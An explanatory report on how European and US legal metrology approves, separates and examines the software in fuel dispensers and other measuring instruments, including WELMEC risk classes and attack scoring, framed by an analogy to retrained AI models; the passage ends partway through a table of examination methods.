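# How legal metrology certifies measuring instruments whose software can be updated, and what this offers for AI models that are retrained

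## What legal metrology controls, and how an instrument passes through it

Legal metrology is the law and official control of measurements used in trade, taxation, safety and law enforcement. It covers fuel dispensers, shop scales, taximeters, and water, gas and electricity meters. Independent examiners assess an instrument's design before it goes on sale, finished instruments are checked before their first use, and inspectors check them again while they are in use. The system was developed for mechanical devices, which stayed as the factory built them unless somebody opened them. Modern instruments depend heavily on software, which manufacturers can replace after approval. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar difficulty, because a model may be trained further after it passes an assessment, and it is then no longer quite the model that the assessors examined.

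### Why the state checks a fuel dispenser

A motorist buying fuel has no practical way to check the litres shown on the pump's display, because the fuel goes into a closed tank that already held some. Erie County's *Consumer Information*, a page for shoppers in New York State, makes the same point about purchases in general, since people do not carry a scale or a tape measure around with them. The station owner reads the same display and can use the level in the underground tank for a rough check on a week's sales, but not on a single delivery. Both sides depend on the meter, and an error in either direction costs one of them money. The International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise national rules, therefore describes a need to protect both buyer and seller.

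The state does not measure each delivery. It sets a limit on how wrong the dispenser may be, and then controls the dispenser itself.

That limit is the maximum permissible error, the largest error the rules allow relative to a known reference value. The error is the indicated volume minus the reference volume. If an inspector dispenses fuel until the display reads 20.00 litres, and a calibrated vessel shows only 19.92 litres came out, the dispenser has over-read by 80 ml, or 0.4%.

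The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Measuring Instruments Directive or MID, puts dispensers for ordinary liquid fuels in accuracy class 0.5. The maximum permissible error in that class is 0.5% for quantities of 2 litres or more, so a 20-litre delivery may be wrong by up to 100 ml. The limit applies whether the customer receives too little fuel or too much. Calculation errors may account for at most one tenth of the limit for the whole system, which is 10 ml on a 20-litre delivery.

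The United States allows the same error at 20 litres but uses a different formula. *Liquid-Measuring Devices* (2025), a chapter of the handbook that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for American weights and measures officials, has a special rule for test deliveries of up to 40 litres. A dispenser in service may be wrong by 20 ml plus 4 ml per litre, which is 100 ml at 20 litres. A new dispenser may be wrong by half as much.

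NIST's *Fundamental Considerations Associated with the Enforcement of Handbook 44 Codes* (2025) explains why the rules allow some error. No mechanical equipment is free of error, so the limit has to be small enough that neither party suffers serious harm and large enough that instruments do not become needlessly expensive or delicate. Equipment also drifts with use, so the American rules are stricter for new instruments than for old ones.

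Sellers can abuse a tolerance. A station that sold 10,000 litres a day through dispensers set to under-deliver by the full tolerance would keep 50 litres a day, though each delivery would be within the legal limit for error. The European Union separately forbids measuring systems that exploit the maximum permissible error or systematically favour any party. American officials likewise expect owners and repairers to adjust instruments as close to zero error as they can.

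An instrument must also meet design requirements to be approved. NIST calls equipment "accurate" if its results fall within the tolerances, and "correct" if it also meets every design requirement. Only correct equipment may go into commercial use. A dispenser could deliver exactly 20 litres in front of the inspector and still fail because its adjusting screw is unprotected.

### From approval to later checks

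The manufacturer first designs the dispenser, then writes the technical documentation and applies for type approval, the decision that a design meets the rules. In Europe, the manufacturer applies to a notified body. Klenovský and Wouters (2024), in *The European single market for measuring instruments*, describe these bodies as independent organisations that a member state has found competent and has notified to the European Commission. The notified body examines the design and issues a certificate if the design passes. In European law, this step is called type examination.

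Approving a design does not establish whether each dispenser later built to it conforms. The European Union requires manufacturers to have procedures that keep series production in conformity, and to take account of any change in the design. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years after an instrument goes on the market. Where an instrument's performance warrants it, they must also test samples of the instruments they have sold and investigate complaints.

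Verification is the check of individual instruments, and for the first one the manufacturer of a fuel dispenser can choose among four routes, which the directive labels with letters:

- **B + F:** the notified body examines the type, then tests the finished dispensers, one by one or by statistical sampling.
- **B + D:** the notified body examines the type and audits the production quality system, and the manufacturer carries out the final tests.
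- **H1:** the notified body examines the design and supervises a quality system that covers design, production and testing.
- **G:** the notified body examines a single dispenser by itself, which suits one-off installations.

Whichever route the manufacturer takes, it then signs a declaration of conformity and puts two marks on the dispenser, the CE marking and a supplementary metrology marking. This arrangement is looser than the one it replaced. Klenovský and Wouters recount that before harmonisation began in 1971, the authority of each country where an instrument was to be used carried out the initial verification itself. Under B + D, much of the confidence in an instrument now depends on audits of the factory that makes it.

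Seals go on before the dispenser enters service. A seal, whether physical or in software, makes an intervention impossible or evident. The verification mark is separate and shows the public that the instrument has passed. Under the US rules in NIST's handbook, nobody should be able to adjust or exchange a measuring element, or alter a parameter that affects the measurement, without breaking a security seal or leaving a trace in an approved electronic record.

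The station owner is the user, and at this point national law largely replaces the European directive. Member states decide whether a given kind of measurement requires a controlled instrument, although they must tell the Commission their reasons if they do not require one. They also decide how often a verification authority returns and what it does on each visit. National rules differ enough that, according to Klenovský and Wouters, one country may not recognise the mark that another country's inspector has put on an instrument in use.

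An American inspection illustrates what a later verification involves. The official runs at least one test delivery of 19 litres or more through an ordinary dispenser and compares the display with a reference measure. If the official doesn't correct for the measure's error, that error and the measure's uncertainty must together be less than a third of the tolerance, or about 33 ml when the tolerance is 100 ml. The official also examines the dispenser itself, and NIST warns against assuming that even a familiar type is unchanged, since the manufacturer may have altered a detail or the owner may have removed a part. A dispenser that fails must be repaired and retested, and the official can take it out of service at once if the error could do serious economic harm.

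Market surveillance covers more than individual dispensers. National authorities check products on the market for the right marks and documents, test samples and follow up complaints, and they can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a product. If the manufacturer or another member state objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Changes after sale can also shift responsibility. If importers or distributors modify an instrument in a way that may affect its compliance, the European Union treats them as the manufacturer, with all the manufacturer's duties.

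### What a seal used to prove

In a mechanical fuel dispenser, the fuel pushed pistons, the pistons turned gears, and the gears turned the number wheels. An adjusting screw set how much fuel corresponded to one turn. A wire through the screw, sealed with crimped lead, was enough to show whether anyone had adjusted it.

An inspector who found the seal intact could therefore infer that examiners had approved the design, somebody had checked that this dispenser matched it and measured correctly, and nobody had since reached the parts that determine the result. Wear could still shift the error, but only slowly, and periodic tests catch it.

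That inference no longer holds when software can be updated. A program now calculates litres from sensor pulses, and it can be replaced over a data connection without breaking any seal on the housing, so a visual inspection will not reveal the change. Unlike wear, an update can alter the dispenser's behaviour completely and at once, and a manufacturer can send it to every dispenser of that type on the same night.

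American rules began to reflect this in the 1990s. If technicians can reconfigure a dispenser remotely with only a password, NIST requires an electronic log of the changes, because a physical seal would not reveal them. This requirement covers changes to settings, but replacing the program raises harder questions about who may do it and whether the old approval still holds. Regulators and manufacturers have had to work out procedures for such updates.

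### The rules and their legal force

Two binding European directives set out what member states' national laws must achieve, and manufacturers must comply with those laws. The MID covers fuel dispensers, utility meters, taximeters and several other kinds of instrument. Directive 2014/31/EU covers non-automatic weighing instruments, such as ordinary shop scales, which need an operator during weighing. Thiel (2025), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology*, counts 14 categories under the two directives and cites an estimate of 345 million instruments sold in Europe each year. Thiel works at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute.

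The directives state what an instrument must achieve and leave most engineering choices to the manufacturer. The MID's software requirements are brief. Manufacturers must identify and secure the software that is critical for the metrological characteristics. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that the instrument meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Certain OIML Recommendations have the same effect under the MID, but for non-automatic weighing instruments only harmonised standards do.

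The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that these technical requirements had not changed for more than 20 years. It extends the MID to charging stations for electric vehicles and dispensers for compressed gases such as hydrogen, and member states must apply the new rules from October 2028. It also lets a charging station show its result on the customer's own device, provided that the result remains traceable to the controlled instrument. The annex on petrol and diesel dispensers is unchanged, and the legislators call for a general revision of the MID.

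OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (D 31, 2023) is the most detailed international text on software. It is an OIML Document, which means it is informative. OIML's Recommendations, by contrast, are model regulations that member states undertake to implement as far as possible. D 31 is written mainly for the committees that draft Recommendations for particular instruments, so it binds a dispenser manufacturer only where a Recommendation or a national law has adopted its content.

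WELMEC, the association of European legal metrology authorities, writes guides for manufacturers and notified bodies. Its *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) introduces the current software guides and takes many of its definitions from D 31. The guides are "purely advisory", and a manufacturer may propose another solution. They still carry weight in practice, because they record what the authorities regard as best practice and the directive gives little detail. WELMEC revised the software guides in 2026 and suggests falling back on the 2025 version of its main guide for 18 months where the changes cause problems.

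The central text in the United States is NIST Handbook 44. The National Council on Weights and Measures, a body of officials and industry representatives, adopts amendments to it, and NIST normally publishes a new edition every year. The current edition is *Specifications, Tolerances, and Other Technical Requirements for Weighing and Measuring Devices* (Chavez Baucom, Benham and colleagues, 2025). The handbook gains legal force when a state or another authority adopts it, and many cite it in a way that automatically includes later amendments.

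### What an AI model is, and what retraining changes

Thiel notes that AI is still rare in measuring instruments, but a fuel dispenser can illustrate the basic terms. Suppose a manufacturer wants to correct the flow signal for the fuel's temperature and thickness, and has plenty of measurements but no exact formula. It could use a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations. Each one multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The displayed volume is V = f(x; w), where x stands for the sensor readings, w for the weights, and f for the program that carries out the calculation.

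A computer sets the weights during training. It takes examples whose true volume is known, runs them through the network, compares the output with the true volume, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. The developers then test the model on examples it has not seen. Running the finished model on new readings in the field is called inference, which does not by itself change the weights. The large language models behind chatbots work on the same principle, but they have billions of weights and process text instead of flow readings.

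Retraining is any further training that changes the weights of a model already in use. It includes fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples. Retraining can leave the program f unchanged and still make the dispenser show a different volume for the same sensor readings. The developers can read every new weight, but they have to run tests to find out which results have changed and by how much.

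A manufacturer can organise retraining in two ways. It can ship the model with fixed weights, collect data from the field, retrain in its own laboratory and release new weights as a batch, perhaps twice a year. The weights don't change between releases, so an examiner can test the exact version that customers will use. Or the dispenser can keep learning at the filling station, adjusting its weights as readings come in, which leaves no release to examine. Two dispensers that were identical when they left the factory will develop different weights as they handle different fuel in different weather, and the weights that an inspector tests in the morning may have changed by the afternoon.

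## Deciding which software is under legal control and separating it from the rest

The computer in a modern fuel dispenser may play advertisements, read loyalty cards and report faults to a service company, as well as run the measuring program. If all of that software were under legal control, the manufacturer would need a new version approved before it could correct a spelling mistake in an advertisement. The examiner therefore has to decide which software can affect the measurement, and the manufacturer has to show that the other software cannot affect it.

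### Tracing the measured value

Software under legal control is called legally relevant. For the European directives, WELMEC defines this as whatever an instrument needs to meet the essential requirements or that affects its compliance with them. WELMEC suggests identifying it by imagining a "measurement chain", the path from the physical quantity to the displayed value and unit. Everything that contributes to this path, directly or indirectly, is legally relevant.

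In a fuel dispenser, the chain starts at the flow sensor, which sends a pulse for each small volume of fuel. One routine counts the pulses and another uses the calibration factor to convert the count to litres. A third may convert the volume to what it would be at 15 °C. Further routines multiply the litres by the unit price, round the result and send the volume and total price to the display. A neural network that corrected the flow signal would also be part of the chain.

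The examiner then looks for anything that influences the chain from outside. For dispensers, WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026) lists settings such as the number of decimal places, the fuel type and the small amount that the display hides at the start of a delivery to allow for the hose expanding. Protective functions are also legally relevant, so if a checksum (a number calculated from a file's contents) guards the litre calculation against changes, both the checksum routine and the stored reference value are included.

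The same function can be legally relevant in one instrument but not in another. A voltmeter that shows the date and time for the user's convenience doesn't need them to measure voltage, so its clock is not legally relevant. In an electricity meter that applies different rates by day and night, the clock is legally relevant because it helps determine the bill.

Modules that only read the result are harder to classify. WELMEC counts a module as legally relevant if it uses the measured value, because it might influence that value, but excludes modules that cannot affect compliance. A loyalty scheme that awards points per litre could fit either description. It stays outside legal control only if the manufacturer can show that it cannot change the result.

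In an OIML example, a sensor determines a weight or volume, a general-purpose computer calculates the price and a printer produces the receipt. All three are legally relevant, but the merchandise system connected to them is not. The manufacturer proposes a list of legally relevant parts in its documentation, and the type evaluation authority decides whether the list is complete.

### The conditions for separation

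Under D 31, all of the software is legally relevant by default if the manufacturer cannot separate it or has no need to. Any modification then requires a new software identification, and the certificate must list every approved version.

Separating the software avoids this default. The basis for separation in European law is point 7.6 of Annex I to the MID, which requires that when an instrument's software has functions besides measuring, the other software must not inadmissibly influence the software that is critical to the measurement. According to WELMEC, this is the only requirement that the directives place on software outside legal control.

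The word "inadmissibly" matters, because some influence is normal. A station's till may need to release a pump or set the unit price. OIML leaves it to the committees for each kind of instrument to define what is inadmissible, and sets these general conditions for separation:

- All data and commands from other modules must pass through a protective interface, which is itself legally relevant.
- Each command must have a fixed, unambiguous effect on the legally relevant software.
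- Other modules may trigger only documented functions.
- The legally relevant software must have priority in the use of the processor, memory and other resources.
- Other modules may not receive measurement data before the primary indication, when the controlled software shows the result.

A protective interface accepts only a short list of permitted commands. In one of OIML's examples, an electricity meter accepts commands to read out certain quantities and answers anything else with an error message. A switch inside the sealed housing allows a technician to also send a command to adjust the calibration factor. In normal use the meter discards that command. WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2023) adds that the interface should be as small as possible, with no unnecessary functions.

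The legally controlled software needs priority on the processor because other software can distort a measurement without changing any data. Suppose a dispenser's sensor sends 100 pulses per litre, and the processor misses 50 of them while it loads a video. Half a litre then goes uncounted, which on a 20-litre delivery is five times the maximum permissible error.

The rule on releasing data prevents another program from getting the measurement first and presenting its own version as the official result. The dispenser can still show a running total during delivery, as long as the legally relevant software produces the display.

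### Two designs from D 31

OIML's first design is for digital sensors connected to a personal computer. The programmer puts all the legally relevant functions into a library, a file of routines that other programs can call. A measurement then proceeds as follows:

1. An ordinary application, such as a shop's till program, calls the library to start a measurement.
2. The sensor sends its reading to the computer in encrypted form.
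3. The library, which contains the only decryption key, decrypts the reading, calculates the result and displays it in its own window.
4. The library then allows the application to read the result.

The application controls the start, so it could skip the call to the library. But it would then have only encrypted readings and could not calculate its own result from them. It also cannot add new commands, because the programmer fixes the library's functions when compiling it.

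The weak point is the key, which sits on an ordinary computer. Anyone who extracts it can write a program that reads the sensor and displays a different result. WELMEC's *Acceptable Solutions* (2026), a collection of ready-made designs, allows manufacturers at lower risk levels to scramble a key within the program file with encryption as simple as a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount. This will not stop a skilled attacker for long. On common operating systems, a library also shares memory with the program that calls it, so a malicious application might search that memory for the key or overwrite the result. Encryption also does not stop a program from imitating the official window and showing a false number in it. OIML offers the design for the normal risk level only.

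For a raised risk level, OIML describes a design with two virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own share of the real computer's memory and processor time. The manufacturer sets up the instrument in three steps:

1. It installs the legally relevant software in one virtual machine and everything else in the other.
2. It configures them so that they can communicate only through the protective interface, and so that the measuring software always has enough resources.
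3. It locks this configuration with an administrator password, writes the password on a label inside the instrument and seals the housing.

Anyone who wants to change the configuration has to open the housing to read the password, which breaks the seal. The other software can no longer search the measuring program's memory, and the measurement continues even if that software crashes or behaves erratically.

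This arrangement still depends on the password staying secret. A technician who remembers it could log in without breaking the seal. A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines could also let a program escape from one into the other, again with the seal intact. The virtual machines also don't protect against a badly designed interface. If the interface accepts a command that alters the calibration factor, the command will pass through the approved channel.

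A manufacturer can go further and use separate hardware. WELMEC's *Examples of Software Examination* (2026) describes an instrument with three processors. One handles software updates, another runs all the other legally relevant functions, and the third runs everything outside legal control. Software on the third processor, such as advertising, then has no access to the measuring processor's memory or computing time, although the two processors still need an interface if they exchange data.

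### Dividing the dispenser's software

WELMEC's chapter on fuel dispensers does not mention advertising or loyalty schemes, so whether they fall under legal control has to be worked out from the general rules. Under those rules, pulse counting, volume conversion, price calculation and the display of litres and price are under legal control, as is the protective interface. The advertising player and the loyalty scheme can remain outside legal control if they meet the conditions for separation.

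Whether a loyalty discount affects legally relevant software depends on how it is applied. Suppose a customer buys 40 litres at €1.80 per litre, and the dispenser shows €72.00. If the loyalty scheme reads that result afterwards and credits €2.00 to the customer's account, it does not affect the measurement or the displayed price. If it lowers the unit price to €1.75 before the delivery starts, the dispenser shows €70.00, and the scheme has influenced a legally relevant calculation. That can be acceptable, but only if the scheme uses a documented command that sets the unit price and does nothing else.

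Once the examiner has accepted the separation, the manufacturer gains considerable freedom. Under WELMEC's 2023 guide, it can change software outside legal control without a conformity assessment, and send it to instruments in use without restriction if the separation is certified. OIML likewise requires no new verification after such an update. For the dispenser, the division would work roughly like this:

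| Change | New approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New advertisement or video player | No | It cannot affect the measurement or the official display |
| New rule for awarding loyalty points | No | The scheme reads the result only after the dispenser has shown it |
| New command that lets the loyalty scheme set the unit price | Yes | It changes the protective interface |
| New rounding method for the price | Yes | It changes the price calculation |
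| New layout for the litres and price | Yes | It changes the official display |

Manufacturers can freely change the content of an update to uncontrolled software, but the update mechanism still needs examination. WELMEC's 2026 guide lists the update procedure for uncontrolled software among the possible routes of attack, and tells examiners to check every interface through which somebody could replace that software. Without this check, a file labelled as an advertisement might overwrite part of the measuring program.

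### Costs and typical weaknesses

To separate the software, the manufacturer has to list the legally relevant modules, document every command and its effect, and perhaps pay for an additional processor. It also has to plan ahead, since any new feature that needs an additional command will require a change to controlled software. For a simple shop scale whose program rarely changes, it may be cheaper to leave everything under legal control. Separation is much more worthwhile for a dispenser whose advertising changes every week.

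When measuring software shares a display with other software, an advertisement might cover the price or imitate the official figures. OIML requires the legally relevant information to be readable at all times and clearly distinguishable from the rest. At the normal risk level, the measuring software can check repeatedly that its window is on top and move it back if it isn't, though the window could be covered briefly between checks. At the raised level, the measuring software can control the whole screen and confine other content to a marked area. WELMEC also describes a design that stops processing measurement data whenever the official display is closed or partly hidden. Showing advertisements on a separate screen avoids most of these problems.

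Operating systems are harder to separate, because legally controlled software and other software may depend on the same one. WELMEC accepts that all, part or none of an operating system may be legally relevant. In most cases, however, the relevant parts include the kernel (the core that controls memory and hardware), the boot loader that starts the system, the user administration and the configuration files. If the manufacturer updates one of these parts, even to fix a security flaw, OIML treats the update as a change to the controlled configuration. The operating system that plays a dispenser's advertisements may therefore need approval even if the advertisements do not.

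WELMEC's 2025 guide exempted operating systems from the detailed requirements if they met certain conditions, such as not allowing anyone to load or change programs. The 2026 revision removed the exemption. A manufacturer can still use such a locked-down system to meet the requirements, but the examiner has to check that it is properly implemented.

Undocumented commands are a further risk. A programmer might add a command for testing the dispenser in the factory and forget to remove it. Examiners can try a few likely commands, but OIML warns that random trials will not generally find hidden ones. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte commands, and trying them all at 100 per second would take more than 16 months. Even then, the examiner might not notice what a successful command had changed.

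Lastly, separation may exist only in the documentation. The manufacturer's diagram may show two blocks joined by a narrow interface, while in the code a routine on the uncontrolled side writes directly to a variable that the price calculation uses. The dispenser may still pass every test delivery, because the routine runs only when a customer presents a loyalty card.

### Following the data through the source code

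Data flow analysis can expose such a shortcut. OIML describes it as a search for every module that helps calculate the result or may affect it. The examiner needs the source code and starts at the port where the sensor's raw data arrive. The examiner finds the routine that reads the data, notes the variable where it stores them, then finds the routine that reads that variable, and continues this way until the result reaches the display. A text editor with a search function is enough for a basic analysis.

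In the dispenser, this trail might include variables named `pulses`, `litres`, `unit_price` and `total`. The examiner searches the whole program for each name. If the loyalty module writes directly to `unit_price`, it has bypassed the protective interface. The manufacturer must then remove this direct access or accept that the loyalty module is legally relevant.

The examiner can follow commands in the same way, from the communication port to the routine that interprets them. If the documentation lists 12 commands and the routine recognises 13, the examiner has found an undocumented command that random testing would probably have missed. For a shared display, the examiner can search for every routine that writes to the screen to see whether a module outside legal control can draw over the price.

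A plain text search for a variable's name will miss code that reaches the variable through its memory address. Analysing the dispenser's own code also reveals little about the operating system beneath it, whose configuration the examiner has to check separately. The method suits conventional programs, in which variables have distinct roles, better than neural networks, in which many weights contribute to each result.

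Many examinations omit this analysis. At the normal examination level, OIML recommends checking separation from the documentation alone, and it adds source code analysis only at the extended level. WELMEC's 2023 guide asks for the source code only in risk class E, the highest, and in the 2026 guide WELMEC considers class C appropriate for fuel dispensers. An examiner who follows this guidance checks whether the manufacturer's description is plausible and tries out some functions, but may never see the code that would show whether the software is actually separated.

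## Examining the software and issuing the certificate

Once the manufacturer and the examiner agree on which modules are legally relevant, the examiner must check whether those modules measure correctly and whether anyone could tamper with them unnoticed. WELMEC rewrote its procedure for the tampering check in 2026. Under the new guides, the examiner reads the manufacturer's documentation, lists what needs protection, looks up the instrument's risk class, checks the protection against a fixed list of attacks and judges whether it is adequate. The results go into a report that supports the certificate.

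### The documentation and the assets

For a fuel dispenser, the manufacturer submits a general description and a list of all legally relevant functions, components and modules, along with the operating system, libraries and interfaces. OIML also expects the manufacturer to state how accurate the algorithms are, including those for price calculation and rounding, and to list every command and its effects. If it is unclear how to test a function, the manufacturer should devise the test and make the programmer available for questions.

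The examiner uses these documents to list the instrument's assets, the things that need protection. WELMEC derives six kinds from the European directives: software, parameters, measurement data, measurement results, inscriptions (such as the unit of measurement), and evidence of an intervention (such as a log of changes). Protection can cover an asset's integrity (nobody has improperly altered it), authenticity (it comes from an authorised source), and availability (the instrument can retrieve it when needed).

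One asset may exist in several places. A dispenser's measurement data go from the flow sensor to the processor and then, in processed form, to the display, and the manufacturer has to protect them in both transfers. Protection can also create new assets. If a manufacturer logs parameter changes, the log needs protection too, because somebody could falsify it.

WELMEC sets three core requirements for these assets:

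- **R1:** Every asset must have adequate protection for its integrity, authenticity and availability.
- **R2:** If the protection reveals changes instead of preventing them, the instrument must provide sufficient, comprehensible evidence for a reasonable period. It must also check itself periodically. After an inadmissible change to software or parameters, it must switch off its indications and make clear that its results are invalid.
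- **R3:** If a change is not meant to trigger a new verification, the evidence must include at least the time and what changed.

R2 lets manufacturers either lock an asset or record every change to it. A record is useful only if it survives until somebody reads it, so the examiner checks that it will last at least the longest expected gap between inspections.

### Risk classes

How strong the protection must be, and how closely the examiner looks at it, depends on the risk class. WELMEC's working groups assign classes to kinds of instrument, and class C applies by default. WELMEC builds each class from three factors: the protection of the software, the depth of the examination, and how closely the software in each instrument must match the approved type. Each factor can be low, middle or high, which gives 27 combinations, but WELMEC considers only six of them practical. It expects no instrument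 to fall into the lowest, class A, and the highest, class F, allows no software outside legal control. That leaves four classes for most purposes:

| Class | Protection must withstand | Examination | Software in each instrument | Highest acceptable risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Simple tools, such as a text editor | Documents and spot checks | Functions match the documentation | 4 |
| C | Simple tools | Documents and spot checks | Legally relevant code identical to the approved type | 3 |
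| D | Sophisticated tools, such as debuggers | Documents and spot checks | As in class C | 2 |
| E | Sophisticated tools | Source code as well | As in class C | 1 |

The difference between classes B and C matters to a manufacturer that revises its programs often. In class B, it can sell instruments with a different implementation under the same certificate, as long as the documentation still describes what the software does. In class C, which WELMEC considers appropriate for fuel dispensers, the legally relevant binary code (the compiled program that the processor runs) must be identical to that of the approved type, so a rewrite would not match even if it produced the same litres and prices.

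### Checking the protection against 13 attacks

WELMEC lists 13 generic "attack vectors", or ways of interfering with an asset. Seven concern the software and parts inside the instrument. An attacker might overload it with other functions, misuse the user interface, interfere with start-up, misuse the administration of the operating system, use software outside legal control, obtain secret keys, or replace physical parts such as memory chips. The other six cover connected devices, downloads of legally relevant software, replacement or removal of whole components, interception of data in transit, accidental changes, and missing or ambiguous software identification.

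Six kinds of asset and 13 attacks make up to 78 pairs, though some don't apply to every instrument. The manufacturer has to show how it deals with each pair that applies. The examiner reads the explanation and tries some of the attacks. On a dispenser, the examiner might start several functions at once and check that a test delivery stays within the maximum permissible error, or plug a device into an open port and try to change a parameter. From class D upwards, the manufacturer also has to look for attacks specific to its design, such as manipulating the time source that an electricity meter uses to switch between rates.

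For each pair, the manufacturer can choose a ready-made "acceptable solution" from WELMEC's collection or design its own. If it chooses a ready-made solution, it doesn't need to do a risk assessment, because WELMEC's software working group is presumed to have done one already. In that case, the examiner checks only that the solution suits the instrument and that the manufacturer has implemented it properly.

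In a mock examination, WELMEC compares four solutions for protecting the user interface of a simple instrument against one attack. A password is insufficient, because WELMEC counts it only as protection against accidental changes. Restricted user permissions are impossible, because the instrument has no operating system. A command interpreter, which is a kind of protective interface, can protect everything except the parameters that users are supposed to set. The manufacturer therefore also adds an audit trail, a protected record of each change to those parameters.

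The required strength of a safeguard can vary with the risk class and the attacker's access to the instrument. WELMEC accepts a four-digit password in class B, but requires at least eight characters of several kinds in class D. An ordinary 32-bit checksum can be enough to detect altered software if the attacker's access is limited. If access is unlimited, the manufacturer needs a cryptographic method such as a digital signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key.

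Solutions can also become obsolete. WELMEC keeps withdrawn ones in the guide with the year and the reason, so that authorities can judge the effect on instruments already in use. Manufacturers and notified bodies can propose new solutions, but must supply a description, a risk analysis and a notified body's evaluation.

### Scoring a manufacturer's own solution

A manufacturer that designs its own protection has to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. WELMEC's *Software Examination by Means of Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the method, which borrows from an international standard for evaluating computer security. The assessor gives each attack points in five categories:

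| Category | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0: less than a day | 19: more than six months |
| Expertise | 0: layman | 8: experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the system | 0: public | 11: known to a few employees |
| Window of opportunity | 0: unlimited access | 10: difficult access |
| Equipment | 0: standard | 9: several purpose-built tools |

More points mean a harder attack. The total gives a probability score: 5 for up to 9 points, 4 for 10 to 13, 3 for 14 to 19, 2 for 20 to 24, and 1 for anything higher. The assessor multiplies this score by an impact of 1 if the attack affects many measurements, or ⅓ if the attacker has to repeat it for each one, and rounds the product to a whole number. The result is the risk score, which must not exceed the limit for the risk class.

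For complicated attacks, the assessor can draw an attack probability tree, which breaks the attacker's goal down into simpler steps. WELMEC's example is a taximeter that calculates the fare from pulses sent along a cable by a sensor at the wheel. A dishonest driver wants more pulses to reach the taximeter, and has two ways to achieve this:

- reach the cable **and** feed in extra pulses by hand with a needle, or
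- reach the cable **and** install a device that produces extra pulses.

WELMEC does not score this tree, so the points below are illustrative values from its tables. They are based on the assumptions that the installation manual shows where the cable runs, that a passenger would probably notice the needle, and that an expert could build and install the device within a week.

| Step or attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
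|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cable | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Feed pulses with a needle | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Install a device | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| **Needle attack** (both steps) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | **10** |
| **Device attack** (both steps) | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | **15** |

When an attack needs two steps, the assessor takes the higher score in each category. The assessor instead adds the expertise and equipment scores, up to a cap, if the steps need both hardware and software skills or tools, which these do not. When the attacker can choose between two attacks, the assessor uses the one with the lower total because it is easier. The overall total is therefore 10, and the probability score is 4.

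The result also depends on which impact score the assessor uses. The driver has to repeat the needle attack on every trip, so its impact is ⅓ and its risk is 4 × ⅓, which rounds up to 2. The device alters every fare, so its impact is 1 and its risk is 3 × 1 = 3. Assessed separately, both attacks are within the class C limit of 3. But if the assessor combines the tree's probability score of 4 with the full impact of 1, the risk is 4 and the taximeter fails. WELMEC explains how to carry the five point scores up the tree, but not how to carry up the impact.

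A cautious manufacturer would improve the design, and the cable is the best place for a countermeasure because both attacks require access to it. Suppose the manufacturer runs the cable through a sealed steel conduit. The driver now needs a special tool to open the conduit (4 points for equipment), and somebody will probably notice the damage (4 points for opportunity). The needle attack rises to 14 points and the device attack to 18. Both then have a probability score of 3, and the taximeter passes class C even at full impact.

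### How far the scores can be trusted

The points depend on the assessor's judgement. In the only example that WELMEC works through completely, an attacker breaks the encryption that protects parameters sent between two components. The attack scores 24 points, which gives a risk of 2, acceptable up to class D. Ten of those points come from rating the attacker's access as "difficult". If another assessor rated it "moderate", the total would fall to 18, the risk would rise to 3, and the same encryption would fail class D.

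WELMEC also lets manufacturers account for the attacker's motivation by giving up to 3 points each for a small financial benefit, a high risk of being suspected and a severe punishment. The sum becomes the minimum score for expertise and equipment, on the reasoning that a poorly motivated attacker will not make much effort. For the taxi driver, one could argue for 1 point for a medium benefit, 3 for the risk of suspicion because only the driver profits, and 1 for a large fine. With this minimum of 5, the original taximeter without a conduit scores 17 for the needle attack and 16 for the device, so it passes class C without any change to the instrument.

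The examiner can ask for more justification if a motivation score seems too high. But WELMEC says that "there is no wrong motivation score" as long as the manufacturer documents its reasons. This makes the adjustment a weak point in the method, especially for instruments whose owners have an obvious financial interest in cheating.

Esche, Salwiczek and Grasso Toro, from the German and Swiss metrology institutes, have worked on formalising the method to prove that its results are reproducible. Formal rules can ensure that two assessors who start with the same points reach the same result, but they cannot determine whether a passenger would notice the needle. WELMEC recommends that people with different responsibilities, such as design, testing, support and marketing, carry out the assessment together.

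### What the 2026 guides changed

Risk classes and attack trees both predate 2026. *The new European software guide for legal metrology* (Richter, Grottker and colleagues, 2006) describes an original guide with risk classes and separate requirements for different instrument configurations. WELMEC's *Software Risk Assessment* (2021) includes attack probability trees.

The main change is that the examiner now starts from the assets and asks how somebody could interfere with them, whatever technology the manufacturer has used. Under the 2025 guide, the examiner started from the instrument's features, such as long-term storage, transmission or an operating system, and applied a set of requirements, called an extension, for each.

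WELMEC lists the gaps this closes. The old storage extension covered only measurement data, and the old transmission extension covered only measurement data and parameters. The new guides also require protection for software and logs wherever the instrument stores or sends them. Changes to legally relevant parameters that users may set must now leave evidence, and locked-down operating systems are no longer exempt.

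WELMEC intends the core requirements to remain valid when technology changes, so a manufacturer with a new kind of sensor or memory should not have to wait for a new extension. But more depends on the examiner, who has to decide whether protection is "adequate" when no ready-made solution exists for comparison. The new risk assessment guide dates from June 2026, so the 18 months in which the 2025 guide can serve as a fallback should end around December 2027. Until then, two notified bodies may examine similar dispensers by different procedures.

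### Six ways to examine software

WELMEC's guides deal mainly with protection. The examiner also needs evidence that the software calculates correctly and does what the documentation describes. OIML recommends six methods for this:

| Method | What the examiner does | Examination level |
|---|---|---|
| Document analysis | Reads the documentation and evaluates the design | Normal and extended |
| Functional tests of measurement | Compares the instrument's results with reference values | Normal and extended |
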